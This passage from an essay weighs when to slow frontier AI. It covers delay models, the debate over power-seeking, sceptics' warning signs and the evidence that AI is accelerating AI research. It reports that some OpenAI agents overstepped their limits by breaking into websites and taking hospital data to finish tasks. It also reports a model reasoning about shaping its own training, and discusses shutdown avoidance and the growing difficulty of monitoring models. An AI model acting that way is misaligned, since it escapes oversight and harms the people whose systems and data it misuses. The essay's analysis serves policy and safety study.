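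The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and assuming that the two technologies start out equally productive makes them much longer. Under that assumption, adopting the new technology early brings almost no gain. After 20 years of 2.6% growth, it is still only about 13% more productive than the old one. A firm would lose much more by waiting if an AI system could double its output next year.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) questions a different assumption, that people learn about the danger just by waiting. He argues that some harms come to light only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years, and has a 40% chance of also doing harm of 3 a year. On average, using it for one year loses 0.2. But if that year reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can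 stop if it is, there is a 60% chance of a second year with the benefit and no harm, and the average result over the two years is a gain of 0.4. If they can't stop, it is a loss of 0.4.

Gans's argument is strong for AI tutors, since a university that sees grades fall can withdraw the tutor next term. It works for extinction only if smaller failures come first and resemble the fatal one closely enough for people to learn how to prevent it. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also fits extinction imperfectly, because it measures damage in lost output and assumes that society carries on afterwards.

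### Future people and present ones

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. By his more cautious estimate, each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Because the galaxies will last for billions of years, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

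This conclusion depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive, and leaves the other perspective for later work. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then increases their expected years of life if

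(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, and most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. The best delays in his models usually run from a few months to a few years. Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. He also expects researchers to learn most once they have the finished system to test, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing before full use.

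He warns that a pause might push research into secret or military projects, come too early to be useful, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom's simplest timing model overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, so that they live 40 more years on average. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive now will die decades from now. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. His formula then gives a best delay of about eight months if 2.5% of people die each year, but about 11 years if 0.75% do, or somewhat less because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

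Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding AI up and calls that position abhorrent. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* defends the paper as having a narrower purpose. It treats the interests of people now alive as one part of a fuller ethics and holds that it helps to study one part at a time. The method is reasonable, but it means the 97% figure doesn't establish how much humanity ought to risk.

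Bostrom's two papers are also less opposed than they look. Both count lives, but the earlier one includes everyone who might ever exist. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes humanity's survival as the goal and adds other dangers, such as nuclear war, that a safe superintelligence might reduce. In this model, waiting another year makes sense if that year's safety work raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than the other dangers lower the chance of reaching it. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to launch at a risk of a few percent. He also warns that self-interested developers would accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques could therefore backfire if they cut the risk from 20% to 10% and a developer that would have held back at 20% decides to launch.

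### Invented probabilities

All these calculations depend on a probability that nobody can observe. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". A critic may therefore say that the results are made up too.

One reply is to work backwards to the level at which a decision changes, as Jones's second model and the break-even example do. The reader then has to judge only whether the true figure is above or below that level. This helps when the level is far from any plausible estimate. It helps much less when one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 10%, because Jones's threshold of 4.9% lies between them. They then have to examine the reasons behind their estimates.

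One of the main reasons for expecting an AI catastrophe is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) finds this reason weak. He argues that showing AI threatens humanity requires a much stronger claim, that many systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. People wrongly infer this, he says, from the fact that power is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

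Researchers who worry about existential risk often point to systems that learned the wrong goal. In one case, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about human values. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

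Thorstad also disputes a mathematical argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards, the best action tends to be one that keeps more options open. A system that is switched off has no options left, so most rewards favour staying on. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states where the AI can only do harmless things such as count sheep. By the same reasoning, most rewards would then favour going to Dreamland, and the danger would have an easy fix. This conclusion seems absurd because counting the possible rewards is a poor guide to the ones that training would actually produce.

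Thorstad's criticism of the theorem is convincing. The exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a system that can identify the right answer can still act against it, as the OpenAI agent that took the hospital data may have done. But that case was far from a bid for permanent control over humanity.

A failed argument for a danger is also not evidence of safety, and Thorstad does not claim that it is. His paper does not address misuse by terrorists, for example. But it should lower estimates that rest on power-seeking, such as a well-known one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In 2021 Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. (He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) The third and fourth steps are that safe systems will be much harder to build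 than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and that some unsafe systems will seek power over people. Thorstad's doubts apply to both. Halving the probabilities of these two steps would lower the total to 1.3%.

That change would move someone from just above Jones's limit of 4.9% to well below it. It makes less difference to the break-even example, where a year's delay would have to remove about 1/18 of the risk instead of 1/70.

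### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Once future generations count, a small change in the probability of extinction can outweigh a large present benefit. If the future could hold 10 million billion people, far fewer than in *Astronomical Waste*, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average. That is more than the 6 million lost to a year's delay in the break-even example. By this reasoning, anyone who could tell a story in which some action lowered the risk by that much could demand almost any sacrifice for it.

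Ignoring very small probabilities, as some people would, lets risks accumulate. Ten thousand decisions that each add just under a one-in-a-million chance of disaster together add nearly 1%. Jones's ceiling on wellbeing doesn't solve the problem either, because it limits how much each person can gain but not the number of people.

Shulman and Thornley have a more practical answer, which is to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They accept the objection that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and they think democratic governments therefore can't use it to set policy. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this objection but weakens the case for caution. A person who thinks the risk is 0.01% and counts only people alive now has little reason to want a delay.

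### Discounting

Economists usually give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a life today, and a life 500 years from now for less than a millionth. Discounting at this rate would shrink the weight of the future lives counted in *Astronomical Waste* to almost nothing.

Many philosophers think it is wrong to care less about people just because they will live later, although it is sensible to discount a benefit that may never arrive. Discounting the future less can favour either more caution or more risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with *γ* at 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does, because the extra years then count for much more.

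In Bostrom's models, discounting favours a later launch if AI would only make lives longer, since most of the extra years are far in the future. If AI would also make life much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Discounting matters little in the break-even example, because a death from disease and a death from runaway AI in the same year get the same discount.

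### Who agreed to the gamble?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But a patient decides for herself, whereas a few companies would be deciding for everyone. That difference matters because the "risk" in his formula can, as he notes, also stand for the share of people who die. By the same calculation, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Jones likewise treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people see a difference.

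Governments impose risks on people who have not individually agreed to them, but usually within limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as a guide to the most risk an industry should impose on any member of the public. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times as much.

The reply is that people with fatal illnesses haven't agreed to a delay either. Their interests do differ from other people's. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10% chance of dying in the next year. If AI could prevent a tenth of deaths at every age, a year's delay would benefit her only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point. For a healthy 20-year-old, a cut of less than 0.01 points would be enough. Many 85-year-olds also care about their grandchildren, as Bostrom points out, and many young people care about their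 parents. An average over all these people can inform a decision, but it gives nobody the authority to make it for them. That is a reason to leave the choice to governments that voters can remove, whether or not the average favors delay.

### The inputs that decide the answer

The choice between AI now and no AI ever depends mostly on whether AI would greatly lengthen lives, how fast extra consumption loses value, and whether future people count. Governments are more likely to face the choice of whether to delay frontier AI by a year, which depends more on the size of the risk and the share of it that a year of safety work would remove. The table shows how many lives a delay would save or lose on average, again assuming that 6 million lives would be lost by waiting.

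| Risk of extinction without a delay | Delay removes 1% of the risk | Delay removes 5% | Delay removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 million saved | 35 million saved | 158 million saved |
| 1% | 5 million lost | 2 million lost | 10 million saved |
| 0.1% | 6 million lost | 6 million lost | 4 million lost |

The choice of column matters as much as the choice of row, though people mostly argue about the row when they argue about AI risk. There is even less evidence for choosing a column, because nobody has measured how much safer a year of research makes a frontier model. The choice also depends on how the delay works. A year in which every leading company tests its systems more thoroughly might belong on the right of the table, but a year in which one company stops and its rivals overtake it might not reduce the risk at all.

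## Which signs would show that it is time to act

People who have argued about the size of the risk for years still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If they disagree because they value different things, new evidence won't bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where the two sides' arguments diverge. They analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show that has featured many AI researchers and executives.

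AI models picked out each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and broke the supporting arguments into premises about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. Claude and DeepSeek each did every step separately, and GPT-4.1 checked their answers against the source and made the final decision. The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed.

This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships. For each conflicting pair, the models then identified the root disagreements, those that did not follow from any other disagreement.

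| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two columns differ because people disagreed unusually often about forecasts and causes, and seldom about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with good AI systems blocking bad ones much as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps changing itself, and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

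The guests of one podcast do not represent the public, or even experts. The 9,182 pairs also contain only 193 conclusions, so a single optimistic argument can appear in about a hundred pairs, although Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error. The finding about values is the least secure. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them, and human coders checked the models' work for only 30 speakers. Values may also matter more when people discuss priorities than when they discuss whether AI is dangerous. The health minister, for example, accepted Hubinger's 10% forecast but still kept his budget on malaria.

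An earlier experiment suggests that time may settle less of the disagreement between the two sides' forecasts than one would hope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks in spring 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

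The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. This is partly because a very small probability stays small even after strong evidence. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and sees evidence ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one moves only to about 1.2%.

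The experiment was small and took place before AI agents could do long tasks, but it shows which evidence each side cares about. The sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and wanted real demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI seeking power. The worried participants would respond more to news about alignment. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities would change neither group's views much.

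### Conditions that sceptics have named

Several sceptics have written down which signs they had not yet seen. Those who were reassured by the absence of these signs should become more concerned if the signs appear.

The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) gave the clearest condition for acting, which is AI agents getting close to doing AI research. It found "not a shred of evidence" that they were close to doing so even at the level of a normal human technician, and concluded that there was "still plenty of time" to solve alignment. It also reported that training larger models on more data had hit a wall.

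Four months later, El Louadi wrote that after sixty years of speculation, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by AI, strategic behaviour by a misaligned system, or misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to fix. He added that AI's measured progress had been smooth, with no sudden acceleration. He also blamed a financial bubble for inflating the fear.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive, because it would need them to mine its metals, make its chips, build its data centers and run its power stations. That reason would disappear only if the whole chain were automated, which they treated as one warning sign. Another was the development of autonomous weapons of mass destruction. In their view, such signs will let people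 know in advance when the risk is becoming credible.

| Condition | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents come close to a human technician's level in AI research | Brookings | Met |
| Larger training runs bring large gains again | Brookings | Met, at least at OpenAI |
| AI progress suddenly accelerates | El Louadi | Partly met |
| AI improves itself in a sustained way | El Louadi | Partly met |
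| A misaligned AI behaves strategically | El Louadi | Partly met |
| Misalignment proves lethal and impossible to fix | El Louadi | Unmet |
| Mining, chip-making, power and transport run without people | Richards and colleagues | Unmet |
| Governments build autonomous weapons of mass destruction | Richards and colleagues | Partly met |
| AI infrastructure grows without human decisions | Richards and colleagues | Unmet |

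The entry on weapons is debatable. Russia has tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead and steer itself across an ocean. But people would still decide whether to launch it, and nothing suggests it runs on anything like a frontier model.

AI has met conditions about what it can do on a computer, but mostly not those about physical power. This supports the sceptics' case and fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. But the physical conditions would be met too late to serve as useful warnings, because AI would have become capable enough to be very hard to stop long before every mine and chip factory ran without people. A terrorist who used AI to engineer a pathogen would need none of this automation. The argument that an AI would protect the people it depends on also assumes that it plans ahead carefully. OpenAI's agents did not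 always do so when they broke into websites to finish small tasks.

### How much AI research AI now does

The Brookings condition set a low threshold, and AI passed it within about 14 months. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

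According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how the company did each type of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

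The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a model grading its own developer's use of it. But even if the true share was half as large, agents were doing far more than Brookings thought they were close to doing. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For a larger gain, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead.

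METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence and tried to estimate how fast AI capabilities were advancing. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that they were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. This is the strongest outside evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but readers can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

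The public data also fit a different explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, so it may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models. METR's access to internal evidence gives its view some weight, but outsiders can't tell how much.

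OpenAI's figures are for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. From 2022 through 2025 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This is the kind of sudden change that El Louadi found missing.

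The acceleration may not be a sign of self-improvement, however. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the acceleration may soon end, but it would still refute the claim that larger training runs had stopped working. The break in loss also doesn't appear in broader measures of what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

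The best evidence against a general acceleration comes from Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) says the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though he may have meant only that AI now helps with most of the work, which could be true even if the work goes no faster. The measurement deserves more weight than his interview remark, although it also comes from the company.

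AI is still much weaker at the parts of research that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations in METR's November tests, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to write code by running the code and rewarding success, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. If people still have to choose the directions, that will limit how fast the rest of the research can go.

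Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, even without more chips. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the first claim and moderately support the second. El Louadi's condition concerns the second claim, for which the evidence remains limited. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, which makes it hard to tell what AI's help would achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

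### Signs of strategic behaviour

The sceptical forecasters wanted demonstrations of AI seeking power, and El Louadi wanted evidence of strategy. Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, found relevant behaviour in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models.

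A model that reasons in this way could behave well in training to keep its aims from changing, then pursue those aims afterwards. GLM-5.3 did not do that. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so its behaviour was strategic but not clearly misaligned. Apollo's concern is that the same reasoning would also preserve bad goals. Several OpenAI agents, by contrast, broke rules their developers wanted them to follow, but mostly to finish the task in front of them. Neither case is evidence of a bid for lasting power. Only a system that both protected its goals strategically and acted against its developers' wishes would fully meet the condition.

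People can recognise such a system only if they can see what it is doing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. People also see very little of what AI systems do directly. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and about 50 of these go to a human reviewer.

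### Why fast progress does not prove the danger

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

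| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

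The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them that month, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours.

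Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then quickly becomes superintelligent, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, first calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised that to about 75%. Their predictions were still much closer than those of most of their critics.

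A catastrophe requires a capable system and also a failure to control it or keep it from people who would misuse it, so people who were right about AI's progress may still be wrong about extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of dangerously capable AI by 2035, and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Her overall estimate is 5%. If Todd's maths scores persuade her that such AI is 90% likely by then, her estimate rises to 9%, but the scores give her no evidence about whether the 10% was right.

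In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the sceptics and the worried participants both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

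Todd's results make very low estimates from superforecasters less reassuring, because those estimates persuade people mainly through the forecasters' record, and their record on AI is now poor. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research and legislation, which could raise both the 10% and the 50% in the example. So the scores are much better evidence against the claim that there is plenty of time than for any particular probability of extinction.

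### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which some 30 countries supported, Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts called the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before it has good evidence may waste money or choose rules that don't work, but one that waits for better evidence may have too little time left to act.

The dilemma gets worse the longer it takes to notice a sign and act on it. METR reported in November 2026 that the acceleration at Anthropic had begun in October 2025, a month before El Louadi published his claim that none had appeared. The change in OpenAI's loss began in February and became public nine months later. California passed a law on catastrophic AI risk a year after its first such bill was vetoed. If it takes nine months to notice a sign and a year to pass a law, the law will come too late for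 any danger that follows the sign by less than 21 months. In six months of 2026, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter.

The dilemma is partly about how to treat ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. Someone who waits for proof is acting on the lower number, while someone who wants to rule out disaster is acting on the higher one. A single probability of extinction hides this gap. More evidence would narrow it, but a few companies hold much of the most useful evidence about AI.

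### Waiting for proof

Waiting for proof has advantages when people can repair the damage from a mistake, as they can with AI tutors. It avoids the premature technical standards that the cautious legislator feared, and it protects the public from rules based only on a campaigner's alarming story.

For extinction, the only conclusive proof is the event itself. Anyone who promises to act once there is proof must therefore mean some weaker evidence, and nobody can tell whether it has arrived unless they say what it is. Brookings specified its evidence, which made its argument testable. People who want action now should likewise say what evidence would make them less worried. The worried forecasters agreed that they should worry less if METR and similar groups look hard and find by 2030 that AI still can't copy itself and avoid shutdown without help.

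### Thresholds that trigger action

Another approach is to agree beforehand on a measurable level of AI capability and on what everyone will do when AI reaches it. A sceptic and a worried person can then support the same law, because the sceptic expects that it will never take effect. Agreeing beforehand also makes it harder for either of them to change the level later.

Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind for AI's contribution to AI development. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company would cross it if overall progress were twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI were plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, thinks the company already has.

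Their disagreement shows how hard thresholds are to apply. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values on both sides of two. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, progress could have doubled without AI causing it. And Anthropic, which has customers and shareholders to consider, decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. A better threshold would specify who judges and what happens if the evidence is unclear. A cautious rule would treat the line as crossed once the top of the plausible range passes it, though this would produce more false alarms.

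Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that several companies could share. Each company would promise not to train past a certain pretraining loss, among other measures, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss helps developers forecast how capable a model will be. But it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable. A threshold based on what finished models can do would avoid this problem, but developers would learn that they had crossed it only after building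 the model.

Agreeing on the action is harder. A threshold gives little protection if crossing it leads only to discussion. Because laws and inspections take time to arrange, the threshold for a slow measure has to come well before the danger. In the example with a 21-month delay, a threshold that AI crosses 12 months before it becomes dangerous comes nine months too late.

### Cheap steps now

Governments can also take steps now that cost little and are easy to undo, such as requiring incident reports, protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a legislature can repeal the rules, and the main loss will be the time spent on paperwork. This approach suits the statistician who doubted every probability, and it gives people information to learn from during any delay.

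These steps would not stop a dangerous model, and a government that took only these steps might see a catastrophe coming without the legal power to prevent it. They are most valuable when combined with thresholds, because they let outsiders learn of changes inside a company sooner. If Anthropic had been required to publish its research estimate every month, outsiders could have watched the share rise during the spring and summer instead of learning about it in September. Combining these steps with thresholds answers the evidence dilemma better than waiting does, because governments can take the less burdensome steps on weak evidence and hold the more burdensome ones until a sign appears that both sides have accepted in advance.

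The United States is now trying something close to the cheap steps. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

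The companies have three months from signing the accord to hire auditors, which is much faster than most legislation. But that deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due, and neither deadline commits the companies to any particular action if an auditor finds a serious fault. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. METR's experience at Anthropic makes this a practical worry, because if a company can redact most of the important evidence, the public may have to take the auditor's word for it. The January standards will show whether the accord is more than a reporting exercise. They would need to name a finding that obliges a company to hold back a model, and let the auditor tell the public when that has happened.
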